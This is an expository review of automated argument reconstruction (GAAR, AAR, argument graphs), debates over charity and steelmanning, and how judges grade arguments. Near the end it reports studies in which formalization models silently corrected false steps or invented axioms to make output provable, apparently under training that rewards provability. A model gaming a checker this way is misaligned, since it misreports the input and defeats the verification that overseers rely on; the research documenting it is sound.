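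### Fallacies, faithfulness and spare premises

GAAR also checks for fallacies before drafting. A formal fallacy is a mistake in logical form, like inferring that it is Tuesday because Ana works on Tuesdays and is at work. An informal fallacy is a mistake in content, like concluding from one bite that all dogs are dangerous. GAAR can put an informal fallacy into valid form because the fault then appears as a doubtful premise. Doing the same with a formal fallacy would add a premise that repairs the mistake an evaluator should notice. GAAR therefore skips the validity test for arguments with formal fallacies.

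One example argument in the GAAR paper concludes that there are no objective moral absolutes because cultures differ widely on questions such as just war, as they would if there were no absolutes. Cultures might disagree even if absolutes existed, so the conclusion does not follow. GAAR's reconstruction keeps this invalid inference. A mistaken finding about fallacies could keep GAAR redrafting forever, so it can revise that finding after a set number of rounds.

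AAR's judge gave one overall verdict on faithfulness, and Ryu and colleagues found that it missed many bad premises. GAAR's judge applies three separate tests:

- **Accuracy:** the premises and conclusion keep the author's meaning. A common failure is a premise about all medicines where the author discussed only one.
- **Completeness:** no premise essential to the argument is missing.
- **Parsimony:** the list contains no rhetoric, repetition or supporting detail that the argument could do without. Connecting premises are exempt, because the argument's structure depends on them.

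The solver also helps remove unnecessary premises. After finding an argument valid, it tests smaller sets of premises to find which are enough to prove the conclusion. The engine then deletes any premise that no minimal proof uses. If an author gives two independent reasons that are each sufficient, the engine keeps both.

### One argument through every stage

Suppose GAAR receives this invented text: "Accidents on Mill Road fell in the year after the council installed speed cameras, which residents had wanted for ages. The cameras clearly reduced accidents."

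**Fallacy detection.** The model should flag the informal fallacy *post hoc ergo propter hoc*, treating one event as the cause of another merely because it came first. There is no formal fallacy, so the argument will go on to the validity test. The model has the diagnosis available while drafting, which should discourage it from inventing better evidence, such as a comparison with roads that got no cameras.

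**Drafting.** A first draft might be:

1. The council installed speed cameras on Mill Road.
2. Accidents on Mill Road fell in the following year.
3. Residents of Mill Road had wanted speed cameras for ages.
4. If any road gets speed cameras and accidents there fall in the following year, the cameras reduced accidents on that road. (implicit)
5. Therefore, the cameras reduced accidents on Mill Road.

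In the translation into logic, m stands for Mill Road, S(x) means "x got speed cameras", F(x) means "accidents on x fell in the following year", D(x) means "residents of x had wanted cameras for ages", and R(x) means "the cameras reduced accidents on x".

| Line | Formula |
|---|---|
| 1 | S(m) |
| 2 | F(m) |
| 3 | D(m) |
| 4 | ∀x ((S(x) ∧ F(x)) → R(x)) |
| 5 (conclusion) | R(m) |

To test validity, the solver adds ¬R(m), the negation of the conclusion, to the premises. Lines 1 and 2 state S(m) and F(m), and line 4, applied to Mill Road, implies R(m) if both are true. R(m) contradicts ¬R(m), so the argument is valid. No proof of R(m) uses D(m), so the engine deletes the line about what residents wanted.

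Translated back into English, line 4 now reads, "For any road x, if x got speed cameras and accidents on x fell in the following year, then the cameras reduced accidents on x."

The draft is complete and has no unnecessary premises, but it is not faithful to the author's argument. The author made a claim about Mill Road, whereas line 4 covers every road. The software sends the judge's objection back to the drafting stage.

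In the second draft, the model replaces line 4 with "If the council installed speed cameras on Mill Road and accidents there fell in the following year, then the cameras reduced accidents there." As a formula, this is (S(m) ∧ F(m)) → R(m). The solver again finds the argument valid, the argument now uses every premise, and the judge accepts the result.

A similar argument in the paper was that we should allow abortion because we allow contraception, which also prevents the development of a potential human being. GAAR's first draft used a principle about anything that prevents such development, and the judge flagged that this would cover abstinence. The second draft mentioned only contraception and abortion.

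The finished list on Mill Road shows an evaluator that the whole argument depends on one conditional, but not whether the cameras worked. The conditional would be false if, for instance, the council had installed the cameras after an unusually bad year and accidents had then returned to normal on their own.

### How good are the reconstructions?

Ryu and colleagues used GAAR to reconstruct 3,175 arguments from debating handbooks, a newspaper's opinion pages and other sources, and set 241 aside for testing. The reconstructions average about eight premises. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classified 41% of the premises as implicit, so a large part of what an evaluator sees was not in the original text.

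The quality tests compared GAAR, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with AAR on the same model and with several models that received the instructions about argument types in a single prompt, with no solver or feedback. An automated judge compared each other system's reconstruction with GAAR's and picked the more faithful one. The win rates exclude ties.

| Method | Valid | Win rate against GAAR on faithfulness |
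|---|---|---|
| GAAR, four argument types | 100% | – |
| GAAR, 60 argument types | 100% | 46.5% |
| AAR | 100% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.2, highest reasoning effort, prompted | 80.8% | 48.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning, prompted | 60.8% | 48.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted | 59.2% | 44.6% |

The engines score 100% on validity because any draft that fails the solver's test goes back for another attempt, so the score reflects the procedure rather than the model's skill at logic. The comparison with prompted models is also uneven. GAAR's instructions tell the model to add any missing premise the proof needs before the solver runs, while the test for prompted models forbids adding, removing or rewording premises. Some failed prompted reconstructions might have passed with the same help.

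GAAR clearly beats AAR on faithfulness, but its small leads over GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model GAAR itself runs on, could be due to chance. Even if all 241 test arguments had produced a winner, two equally good methods could easily have ended up with any split between about 44% and 56%, and both leads fall inside that range. For someone who already has a strong model and a good prompt, the engine therefore mainly adds a guarantee of valid form, apparently without making the result less faithful.

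The automated judge was again Claude Sonnet 4.5, which might favour drafts that the same model had already approved inside the loop. With GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as judges, AAR's win rate rose to 27.3% and 32.4%, still well below half. A human expert also checked samples of the automated work and found that 99.0% of 209 translations into logic and 89.2% of 120 faithfulness verdicts were correct. An error rate of roughly one verdict in nine is too small to explain AAR's 21.4%, but it is far larger than the gap between 48.8% and an even split. Because only one expert checked the samples, it is unknown how often a second would have agreed.

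Further experiments compared the full GAAR engine with versions that had parts removed. Without any faithfulness criteria, the reduced engine won only 25.3% of comparisons. It won 38.2% with a single coarse criterion, and between 45.9% and 48.6% with just one of the three separate tests removed. So the engine needs a faithfulness check, but none of the three tests accounts for much by itself. The fallacy stage helped most on arguments with formal fallacies, where the full engine won 73.6% of comparisons, compared with 56.3% on arguments with no fallacy.

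### Recording support and attack in a graph

Suppose a councillor answers the Mill Road argument by pointing out that a bypass opened in the same month as the cameras went up. She accepts that the cameras went up and that accidents fell, but denies that these facts show what caused the fall. Philosophers call this reply an undercut because it attacks the inference rather than the premises. A rebuttal attacks a claim directly, for instance by denying that accidents fell at all. A list of premises has no separate place for the bypass, which is only a reason to doubt the connecting premise.

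*An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a text into an argument graph, in which each claim is a node and arrows show which claims support or attack which others. A language model first lists the claims in the text and picks out the main conclusion. It then finds the claims that support or attack the conclusion, does the same for each of those claims, and continues until none are left. Later steps add implicit premises and separate premises that work only together from those that give independent reasons. If an attack is an undercut, the system points its arrow at the inference. The system allows no loops, since a claim cannot help to support itself.

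In this system's graph, an arrow from "accidents fell" to "the cameras reduced accidents" means only that the author offers the first claim as a reason for the second, however weak that reason is. The system doesn't test whether the conclusion follows deductively, so the graph needs no premise connecting the two claims. But the graph also doesn't show whether the support is sufficient.

Software can use a graph to calculate which claims survive the attacks on them, using formal argumentation frameworks that date from the 1990s. The inference about the cameras fails as long as nobody answers the point about the bypass. If a resident replies that the bypass opened a year later, the reply defeats the undercut and the inference stands again. The calculation takes the claims and attacks as given, so somebody still has to decide whether the resident is right.

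Pirozelli and colleagues tested their system on 42 short arguments from a textbook that includes the author's diagrams. The system found the right main conclusion 92.5% of the time, and about 81% of the scored links matched. Two annotators gave the graphs an average of 2.92 out of 3 for faithfulness. Only eight of the arguments contained undercuts, so the test shows little about how well the system handles them.

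The system did poorly on longer texts. On a standard collection of student essays, it scored 0.41 out of 100 for finding links, while an earlier specialised system scored 55.72. Pirozelli and colleagues attribute most of the problem to the scoring, which required an exact match with the annotators' choice of passages, so one extra word counted as a miss. But when they gave the system the correct passages, its score on the essays rose only to 22.88, so it must also have been missing many of the links between them. On biomedical abstracts, which are shorter, providing the correct passages raised the score from 20.82 to 51.51.

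Graphs can also contain structural errors, such as a loop of claims that support one another or an arrow to a claim that does not exist. Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, added such errors to graphs that human annotators had drawn for 112 short texts. A language model reviewing the graphs caught at least 96% of each type of error. It also reported errors in 11 of the 112 correct graphs, sometimes because it mistook a premise that blocks an argument for one that supports it, and on 6% of them its verdict changed between identical runs. A simple program made none of these mistakes and took about a millisecond per graph, compared with nearly three seconds for the model. Bąba and Chudziak conclude that exact tools should check whatever they can decide, and the model should judge whether the graph fits the text. AAR and GAAR already divide the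 work between solver and judge in a similar way.

Feng and Hunter combine graphs with a solver. For each arrow, they tell a language model whether the link is support or attack and ask it to write the implicit premises that would explain the link. A separate parser translates the sentences into logic, and a SAT solver tests whether the claim now follows or is contradicted. Because the model is given the relation, the method can explain a link that someone has already identified but is not designed to discover new ones.

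The method also has to match phrases that are worded differently, because a solver treats "walking" and "moving" as unrelated symbols. Feng and Hunter measure how similar two phrases are in meaning and give them the same symbol if the score exceeds a threshold (0.6 in their example). "A tiger is walking" and "a tiger is moving" score 0.85, so the solver can infer that a walking tiger is moving. But similarity is symmetric, so the same rule would also let the solver infer that a moving tiger is walking, when it might be swimming.

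## Should an evaluator judge the argument as written or its strongest version?

An evaluator could turn almost any text into a good argument by adding enough missing premises. How much it should add depends on the purpose of the evaluation, and people often treat three different tasks as one.

Sometimes the task is to report what the author argued, including any gaps. In *A New Approach to Charity*, Govier imagines a letter to a newspaper saying that Calgary is an unfriendly city because the people at the zoo were unfriendly to the writer. The word "because" shows that the writer is offering this one experience as a reason. A faithful reconstruction keeps the hasty inference from that experience to the whole city.

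Sometimes the text is unclear, and the evaluator has to choose the best reading. In another of Govier's examples, the president of Atomic Energy of Canada claimed that reactor waste "can be safely disposed of" in deep underground vaults. He could have meant that the vaults pose no risk, or only a small and acceptable one. Govier takes him to have meant the second, because the wording allows it and it is more likely to be true.

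Sometimes the task is to build a better argument than the author gave. A survey of several thousand visitors to ten Canadian cities might provide a good argument for the letter writer's conclusion that Calgary is unfriendly, but it would not be the letter writer's argument.

### The principle of charity

The usual advice about unclear arguments is to follow the principle of charity. As Govier recounts, Neil Wilson introduced the principle in 1959 as a rule for translators, who should take a name to refer to whatever makes the largest number of the speaker's statements true. W. V. O. Quine applied it to the translation of completely unfamiliar languages. Donald Davidson went further, arguing that we cannot understand other people unless we assume they are right about most things.

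Writers on everyday argument then adapted the principle. Michael Scriven told critics to interpret a passage in the best possible way, if necessary by reinterpreting it slightly to mean what a sensible person would more likely have meant. Ralph Johnson adopted this rule. According to Adler's *Why Be Charitable?*, he did so mainly because he thought we owe other people fairness, and secondarily out of prudence, since an author can easily reword a badly interpreted argument to escape the criticism.

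In *Uncharitable Thoughts About Charity*, Govier replied that Scriven's principle is ambiguous, and her later essay sets out the main possibilities. The "best" interpretation might just be the most careful one, which nobody would object to. It might also be the most rational argument a critic can get out of the passage, even when the wording suggests a different argument. She calls this second policy strong charity and rejects it. One of her examples, taken from Paul Thagard and Richard Nisbett, is a passage in which Hegel describes a moving thing as both here and not here at the same moment. A charitable translator could remove the contradiction, but Hegel apparently meant it, so the translation would hide what he thought.

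Govier recommends moderate charity instead. A critic first considers the wording, the context and what is known about the author. If these support two readings equally well, the critic picks the one that makes the argument more plausible. Govier applies this to a newspaper column about the boycotts of the 1980 and 1984 Olympics. The columnist wrote that nuclear weapons "will not disappear" and that the hostility between the superpowers would not abate. Both claims would be easier to defend with "in the near future" added, but he had introduced them with "Two things are certain". Govier therefore leaves them as written and finds the argument seriously flawed.

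The column also undermines Johnson's appeal to fairness. It had perhaps 100,000 readers, and some of them might have accepted the modest claim and come to believe the bold one. Fairness to those readers would mean pointing out the ambiguity. Govier bases moderate charity on the purpose of arguing. People who exchange arguments are normally trying to give good reasons for things they believe, so a critic should presume this until there is evidence against it. She thinks a critic need not presume this of a twenty-second television advertisement.

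Philosophers still disagree about the basis of the principle of charity. *Charity for moral reasons?* (Stevens, 2021) defends it on moral grounds, while *Charity Principles in Philosophical Argumentation* (2025) treats it mainly as a pragmatic rule of interpretation. Govier admits that her version leaves some practical questions open. The evidence for two readings is seldom exactly equal, and a critic may have to choose between a reading with bad premises and good reasoning and one with good premises and bad reasoning. Anyone writing instructions for an automated judge has to settle these questions or leave them to the model.

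### The case for the strongest version

Steelmanning goes beyond charity because it allows the critic to add things the author never said. The name is a play on "straw man", a weak version of an opponent's argument that a critic sets up to knock down. The practice is older than the name. *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* quotes Steven Kaas's 2008 advice that people who want to produce truth should fix their opponents' arguments for them.

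The main reason to judge the strongest version is that someone who refutes the letter about the zoo has learned nothing about whether Calgary is friendly. Jonathan Adler made a similar point about testing, which Govier quotes. If the aim is to find out whether a conclusion is correct, the critic should put the argument in its strongest form, because a severe test is more likely than an easy one to expose a flaw in the reasoning.

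*On the Contrary* compares repairing a faulty criticism to accepting a colleague's code change with a few corrections, as programmers often do. Someone who repairs the criticism may discover a real weakness in their own view, but they learn nothing if they only rebut the faulty version. Addison (2023), in *In favor of steelmanning*, imagines a person who dislikes dogs and whose friend advises getting one to cheer up. Most of the friend's reasons, such as how joyful dogs are, don't persuade this person, but the remark that a dog makes the house feel less empty gives them the better idea of getting a cat.

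### The case against it

Govier replies to Adler that changing the premises changes the argument being tested. The result may show whether the conclusion follows from the improved premises, but the author didn't give those premises, so a grade for the improved argument no longer describes the text. Govier adds that strong charity can hide real carelessness, and that it makes other people sound like the critic, since critics have only their own standards of what is sensible.

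*Dangers of steelmanning / principle of charity* illustrates this last worry with an ancient Roman who travels to the present and reads an article in favour of higher unemployment benefits. The article's appeal to equality makes no sense to him, so he charitably concludes that the benefits would display the nation's power and please Annona, the goddess associated with the Roman grain dole. He now thinks better of the proposal, but he has misunderstood its author and has not had to question his own beliefs. He may also give his new argument some of the credibility that the original earned from its many intelligent supporters.

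Scott Aikin and John Casey call improving an opponent's argument "iron manning", and they argue that it can be a fallacy. Their main example in *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014) is a television interview in which Lesley Stahl asked the Republican congressman Eric Cantor to reconcile his party's opposition to tax rises with Ronald Reagan's having raised taxes. Cantor falsely denied that Reagan ever had. A blogger defended him by pointing out that the top rate of income tax fell from 70% to 28% under Reagan. The claim that taxes fell overall is much easier to defend, but Cantor had not made it. By presenting it as Cantor's view, the blogger credited him with a better argument and made Stahl's accurate correction look like a mistake.

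Aikin and Casey accept that improving an argument is often good, as when a teacher restates a student's half-formed objection to show how it could be developed. They consider it a fallacy when the improved argument is unlikely to be relevant or successful, or when improving it would take time needed for more important matters, encourage the speaker to offer more bad arguments, or make earlier critics seem to have attacked a straw man.

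### Replies on each side

Defenders of steelmanning answer the charge of misrepresentation by labelling the steelman as their own work. Addison says that a steelman should be the strongest version in its builder's eyes, and compares it to fan fiction about somebody else's idea, which nobody mistakes for the original. A comment under *Dangers of steelmanning* similarly says that a charitable reading should contain only what the author would recognise as their own, while a steelman belongs to its builder, who should say so. On this view, the blogger's mistake was to attribute the better argument to Cantor. Adler also answered the worry about whitewashing, in a later article that Govier describes. He thought that even a fairly strong principle of charity would not eliminate fallacies.

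The label works well in a conversation, where the author can object, but less well for a score in a table, because a reader who sees 0.8 cannot tell how much of it is due to the author's own argument. Labelling also does nothing about the risk that the "improved" argument is worse than the original, which *On the Contrary* concedes is serious. It suggests using the Ideological Turing Test, Bryan Caplan's term for a test in which people try to present an opponent's view as persuasively as the opponent would. Someone who cannot do this is poorly placed to improve the opponent's argument.

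Critics have to admit that grading an argument as written cannot settle what to believe. In *OSSA Day 3*, Aikin and Casey report that when they presented their idea at a conference, one audience member said that people should ideally want to argue with the very best opponents, and another asked whether one could improve a view in order to defeat the better version. They grant much of this in their own paper, which says that a person who cannot find a strong opponent may have to construct one. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how often the improved version is worth building and how easily people forget who built it.

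### One argument judged both ways

Suppose a report on a new language model contains the sentence "The model refused every harmful request in testing, so it is safe to deploy." With the connecting premise that Ryu and colleagues use for inductive arguments, the argument as written is:

1. The model refused every harmful request in testing.
2. If the model refused every harmful request in testing, it is safe to deploy. (connecting premise)
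3. Therefore, the model is safe to deploy.

"Safe" is unclear here, as it was for nuclear waste. No amount of testing could show that there is no risk at all, so a charitable reader will take "safe" to mean that the risk is acceptably small. Even then the support is too weak, because the sentence leaves out how many requests the testers tried and whether these resembled what real users will send. A model that refuses every harmful request can also be dangerous in other ways, for instance by giving wrong medical advice to someone who asks an innocent question. Premise 1 may well be true, but premise 2 is not acceptable without more information, so the argument is unsound.

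A stronger version might run:

1. The model refused every harmful request in testing.
2. The test contained 3,000 harmful requests, drawn at random from those that users send to similar models. (added)
3. If the model refused 3,000 such requests, it will probably comply with fewer than one in 1,000 after release. (added)
4. Complying with fewer than one harmful request in 1,000 is an acceptable risk, and the model poses no other serious risk. (added)
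5. Therefore, the model is safe to deploy.

Arithmetic gives premise 3 some support. A model that complied with one harmful request in 1,000 would have about a 5% chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of refusing 3,000 in a row, so 3,000 straight refusals are good evidence that the true rate is lower. The premise could still fail if users kept rewording a refused request until the model complied. Premise 4 depends on how much damage a single answer could do. If all four premises are acceptable, they support the conclusion well.

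The original argument depends on the tests resembling real use, so a faithful reconstruction can list that as an implicit premise. Listing it exposes a weakness, because the author gave no reason to believe it. The 3,000 randomly drawn requests, by contrast, are evidence that the evaluator made up.

| Version judged | Verdict | Use |
|---|---|---|
| As written | Unsound, because the tests as described give too little support | Grading whoever wrote the sentence, and telling them what is missing |
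| Strongest version | Sound if premises 1 to 4 are acceptable | Deciding what to check before releasing the model |

Neither verdict shows whether the model is safe. Suppose the developers find that the test consisted of 40 bluntly worded requests in English. Premise 2 is then false, and the stronger argument fails too. If they find instead that every premise holds, they have a good reason to release the model, but the original sentence still deserves the same grade.

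### Two written rules

Researchers who use human or automated judges have to write down which version of an argument to judge. For LMCA, Cooper and colleagues tell raters to read both the position and the critique "somewhat literally, with minimal interpretation". In one of their examples, the position is only that the single transferable vote, in which voters rank the candidates, resists tactical voting better than first-past-the-post does. A critique objecting that the system elects more extreme candidates gets 0 for centrality. Whether the system is better overall is not part of the position, even though people who hold it usually think so.

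If the position is still ambiguous, raters give extra weight to the plausible reading least favourable to the critique, and this can decide the score. Suppose a critique completely refutes one of two equally plausible readings but has no force against the other. A plain average would give it half marks, but under the rubric it should get a very low score. If the reading that favours the critique is much more plausible, the score should fall somewhere in between, with the unfavourable reading counting for somewhat more than its probability. In the case of the sentence about deployment, the critique that no AI system is ever completely safe would get little credit, because it refutes only the claim that there is no risk. The critique that the model complies whenever users split a harmful request into innocent-looking steps would get much more, because this is a problem on either reading.

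The rubric also treats a critique as weaker if a minor and obvious change to the position would answer it. Cooper and colleagues make an exception for positions that propose a method or an experiment. For example, a critique that points out an obvious loophole in a proposed AI safety technique should still score highly, even if the loophole is easy to close. This seems right, since anyone who followed the proposal as written would run into the problem.

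LMCA raters read the position charitably but not the critiques, because the critiques are what they are grading. A critique does little damage to a position that survives on a plausible reading. Critics can see the ambiguity before they write and can answer both readings, so letting them choose the weaker one would reward straw men. If raters also repaired the critiques, they would be giving critics credit for the raters' own ideas.

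In practice, raters find it hard to withhold that credit. Cooper and colleagues report that a vague critique sometimes points towards an objection the rater already knows is good, so it is hard to tell whether the critique itself makes the objection. Language models occasionally seem to make a correct point by accident and then show in the next few sentences that they have not understood it. The team suggests using more positions that only a detailed critique can answer, because a rater can easily read a simple, obvious point into a vague text but is less likely to read in a sophisticated point.

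Ryu and colleagues wrote a stricter rule for the automated judge that compares GAAR's reconstructions with those of other systems. They tell it to prefer the reconstruction that better captures the original argument as written, including any gaps and fallacies, and they count "artificially strengthening weak or fallacious reasoning" as misrepresentation. The judge may accept a connecting premise that the author clearly implied, but it should penalise one that repairs a fallacy or fills a gap the author left open. It could therefore accept the first reconstruction of the deployment argument but should mark down the second for inventing 3,000 test requests.

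The judge inside the GAAR engine, which decides whether a draft needs more work, has different instructions. Ryu and colleagues tell it to follow the principle of charity and "prefer the strongest sensible reading of ambiguous passages". The two sets of instructions are compatible if charity only means choosing between meanings that the text allows, as in Govier's moderate version. But a model may not keep to that limit, and a generous judge inside the engine could approve a premise that the comparison judge would then penalise as a repair.

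The rule against repairs is the better choice for grading a model's reasoning. The grade should describe what the model wrote, especially if developers will use it for training. If a judge silently filled gaps, a model that left out the evidence about the tests would get the same reward as one that supplied it, so training would not encourage the model to include it. Aikin and Casey see the same danger in classrooms, where students may make more badly stated remarks if the teacher always improves them.

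LMCA's protection of the position is more useful for finding out whether a claim is true, because it stops a critic from dismissing the claim based on its least defensible reading. But LMCA allows only obvious small repairs. In a full search for the truth, an evaluator would test the best available argument on each side, whoever thought of it, and then check every premise the evaluator had added.

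## When does reconstruction give a wrong verdict?

An evaluator may call a bad argument sound because the reconstruction repaired it, or reject a reasonable argument because the reconstruction gave it a stronger premise than the text states. Both errors can occur when a person reconstructs an argument by hand, and also when the AAR and GAAR engines redraft it until it passes tests for validity and faithfulness.

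### Forcing an argument into deductive form

Suppose a colleague says that Ana has been at work on each of the last ten Tuesdays, so she will probably be there next Tuesday. Software that expects every argument to be deductive might write:

1. Ana was at work on each of the last ten Tuesdays.
2. Anyone who is at work on ten Tuesdays in a row is at work on every Tuesday.
3. Therefore, Ana will be at work next Tuesday.

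This is valid, but premise 2 is false, because even people who rarely miss a Tuesday take holidays. The evaluator will call the argument unsound, although the colleague said only "probably" and ten Tuesdays are good evidence for that.

When Ryu and colleagues tested AAR on debates about politics, law and society, it wrongly recast 80.6% of the inductive arguments as deductive ones and failed to reconstruct 81.6% of the informal fallacies properly.

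Reconstruction can also make a fallacious argument seem better than it is. Suppose an author argues that a bypass must be a bad idea because the councillor who proposed it has a conviction for fraud. An engine designed to produce a reasonable, valid argument might add that the councillor falsified the traffic figures. The author said nothing about the figures, so the evaluator would be assessing a serious objection instead of the personal attack the author made.

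The two percentages are shares of the inductive arguments and of the informal fallacies, not of all the arguments AAR processed. Both figures are rough because OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did the marking and the whole test set has only 241 arguments. But even if GPT-5.2 wrongly faulted AAR on a quarter of the inductive arguments, AAR still distorted more than half of them.

### Misstated, missing and unnecessary premises

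Ryu and colleagues also counted three faults in the content of the premises. Of all the reconstructions that GPT-5.2 checked, 44.2% had misstated premises, 20.0% were missing premises and 48.3% had unnecessary ones. These shares add up to more than 100% because one reconstruction can have several faults. The paper is less clear about which engine produced these reconstructions. Its figure presents the faults as those of AAR, but its text describes an engine that could already handle non-deductive arguments and fallacies.

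Misstated premises are often too general. A tenant might argue that her landlord should repair the boiler because he promised to. If the software states her premise as "everyone should keep every promise", an evaluator can refute it with the case of someone who promised to help with a burglary. But the tenant needs only the claim that this landlord should keep this promise.

In an example from the paper on AAR, a reviewer complained that a paper on prompting left two questions open: whether a model can break down questions very unlike the examples it has seen, and what makes it combine the partial answers correctly. The unaided model's draft listed both complaints but failed the validity test because it lacked a connecting premise. After several rounds of feedback, AAR produced a valid version in which only the first complaint is asserted. The second appears only as an alternative inside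 a conditional, under which failing on either question is enough.

Ryu and colleagues count this version as faithful, but it could lead to a wrong verdict. If the paper answered the first question but not the second, the only factual premise would be false, and the evaluator would dismiss a criticism that was half right.

An unnecessary premise can cause a wrong verdict when the evaluator requires every premise to be true, as one of the two scoring rules in the AAR paper does. In the argument that speed cameras reduced accidents on Mill Road, an early draft included the claim that residents had wanted cameras for ages. If they had asked for them only that spring, the argument would fail under this rule because of a detail that has no bearing on accidents. In 32.2% of reconstructions, at least one premise was not used to prove the conclusion.

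GAAR deletes such premises unless they belong to an independent proof. When it keeps them, the same scoring rule causes a different problem. One essay in its dataset argues against mandatory vaccination and contains a fallacy that GPT-5.2 inserted. GAAR's reconstruction gives two proofs of the conclusion. The first combines four reasons: mandates violate bodily autonomy, damage trust, ignore differences in individual risk, and have less intrusive alternatives. The second relies on the premises that Anthony Fauci says a free society cannot force people into medical procedures, and that if he says so, mandates should end.

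The second route is a bare appeal to Fauci's authority. An evaluator who required every premise to be true would reject the whole essay because of it, even though the first route doesn't depend on him. To avoid this, the evaluator has to test each route separately and accept the argument if either one succeeds.

### Validity is cheap

Ryu and colleagues use a dog bite as their example of a hasty generalisation: "His dog bit me, so all dogs are vicious." With a connecting premise, it becomes:

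1. His dog bit me.
2. If his dog bit me, all dogs are vicious. (connecting premise)
3. Therefore, all dogs are vicious.

This argument is valid. So is this one: a local vet found fleas on most of the 4,000 dogs she examined; if she did, fleas are common among dogs in the area; therefore, fleas are common among dogs in the area. The solver gives both the same result because they have the same form. A perfect validity score therefore shows very little about the quality of the reasoning, and the evaluator still has to decide whether the connecting premise is believable.

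The defence of this method is that it exposes the argument's weak point. Someone who feels that the remark about dogs is unfair, but can't say why, can point to line 2. They can also test it, since one gentle dog is enough to show that a single bite does not make all dogs vicious. Ryu and colleagues cite work in informal logic by Richard Feldman and Leo Groarke for the claim that any non-deductive argument can take this form.

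How much this helps depends on the argument. Line 2, about the dogs, is obviously absurd. The connecting premise in the vaccination essay, that mandates should be ended if they have all four drawbacks, is harder to judge. An evaluator has to weigh the drawbacks against the illness that mandates prevent, which is most of the original dispute, and stating the question as a single premise doesn't make it easier to answer.

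Other connecting premises are too obviously true to be informative. AAR's version of the complaint about prompting includes the premise that if the paper fails to provide insights on key questions, it lacks insights on key questions. Premises like this distort any score that averages over the list. Ryu and colleagues rate each premise from 1 to 5 and treat 3 or more as true. An argument with three trivial premises rated 5 and one crucial premise rated 1 has a plain average of 4, so it passes.

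Their second scoring rule is meant to prevent this by weighting each premise from 0 to 2, with less trivial premises weighted more. In the example, the trivial premises would get a weight of 0 and the score would fall to 1. The weighting made little difference to how well models agreed with human annotators, and sometimes made agreement slightly worse. Ryu and colleagues found that people and models differed somewhat on which premises were trivial.

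### When the formula does not match the sentence

A solver tests formulas, so its result applies to the English argument only if the translation is right. For example, the argument "Only members may vote. Ben is a member. So Ben may vote." is invalid, because Ben might be a member who is too young to vote. If M(x) means "x is a member" and V(x) means "x may vote", the first sentence is ∀x (V(x) → M(x)), since anyone who may vote must be a member. If the software writes ∀x (M(x) → V(x)) instead, the solver will find the argument valid.

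*Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) gives automated judges a checklist for catching such mistakes. The checklist covers reversed implications, swapped roles (such as who did something and who had it done to them), claims about particular individuals that the formula extends to everyone, and errors in the scope of "not" or the order of "every" and "some". For example, "Every pupil read some book" is true if each pupil read a different one, but a formula with "every" and "some" in the wrong order would require a single book that they all read.

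Software can also lose a distinction by using one symbol for two ideas. GAAR's first reconstruction of the argument that we should allow abortion because we allow contraception used one symbol for both "we allow" and "we should allow". The solver found the argument valid, partly because the symbol hid the step from what people do to what they ought to do. The faithfulness judge flagged the missing "should" in the conclusion. The second draft used separate symbols and stated the step as an explicit premise, which an evaluator could question.

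Mathematicians face the same problem when they use language models to translate written proofs into Lean, a formal language with software that checks every step. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that a successful check does not guarantee that the written proof is correct. One of their examples is the theorem that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, which is true because p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1).

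A deliberately faulty proof factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but at x = 0 that product is −1, whereas p(0) is 1. When told to write this argument up in Lean, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra returned a correct proof with the right factors. The Lean check establishes the theorem, but a grader should still fail the original written argument.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Lean-checked proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up in finite time. In one lemma, the written paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, but the closest Lean result needs five. They claim only that the Lean check does not cover all of the written proof, not that the proof is wrong. They also prove that no program could resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, but this worst-case result doesn't show how often translation fails.

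*FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) took 12,784 steps from solutions that human experts had marked as correct and used a language model to alter each step slightly to make it false. Eight systems translated both versions into Lean, and a theorem prover tried to prove or refute each translation. If the translation of a false step was provable, the translating system had silently corrected the error.

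In one case, a step assumed that 3ˣ = 5, and the alteration changed a later figure from 45 to 51. A system called Kimina correctly treated x as a real number in the correct version, but treated it as a whole number in the false one. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and any conclusion follows from an impossible assumption, including the wrong figure.

All four specialised translation systems often made silent corrections. Goedel, which handled correct steps best, also made them most often on the three harder sets of problems. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, made them much less often. Cornish and colleagues think the likely cause is training that rewards provable output. Their method can miss other changes of meaning, since a translation can keep a true step true while altering what it is about.

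AAR and GAAR also redraft whatever the solver rejects, so they are under a similar pressure. A human expert checked GAAR's translations and found nearly all of them correct, so outright mistranslation seems to be rare there. But an automated judge may not catch the errors that remain. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) tested models that translated an argument and proved it in two separate stages. GPT-5 sometimes invented axioms in the proof stage, which can be detected by comparing the two stages. DeepSeek-R1 mistranslated premises in the translation stage, and automated judges could not detect these errors.

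### Premises the author never stated

Even a correct translation may contain many premises that the author did not write. About 41% of the premises in Arguinas, the dataset of GAAR's reconstructions, are implicit. The share is 52% for arguments from the 2010 edition of a debating handbook and 38% for non-fallacious arguments that language models wrote on debate topics. Ryu and colleagues infer that models leave fewer premises unstated than people do.

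Many of these premises only spell out an inference the author plainly made, but others require a choice. One passage in the 1950 edition of the handbook argues that animal experiments save lives, citing the smallpox vaccine and the discovery of insulin. GAAR's last premise is that if animal experimentation saves human lives, we should not ban all animal testing. The passage doesn't state this premise, and even the conclusion comes from the passage's heading.

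An evaluator who thinks that saving lives cannot justify making animals suffer will reject the argument because of that premise. The handbook's argument may have rested on a more cautious view, for example that saving lives is a strong reason that opponents of testing have to outweigh. The evaluator's verdict therefore depends partly on which premise GAAR chose.

Human graders also add content as they read, which is one reason Cooper and colleagues found vague or accidentally correct critiques hard to score for LMCA. In one case, raters disagreed about how much credit to give a critique that made a correct first point but followed it with an example so wrong that it made the critique more confusing.

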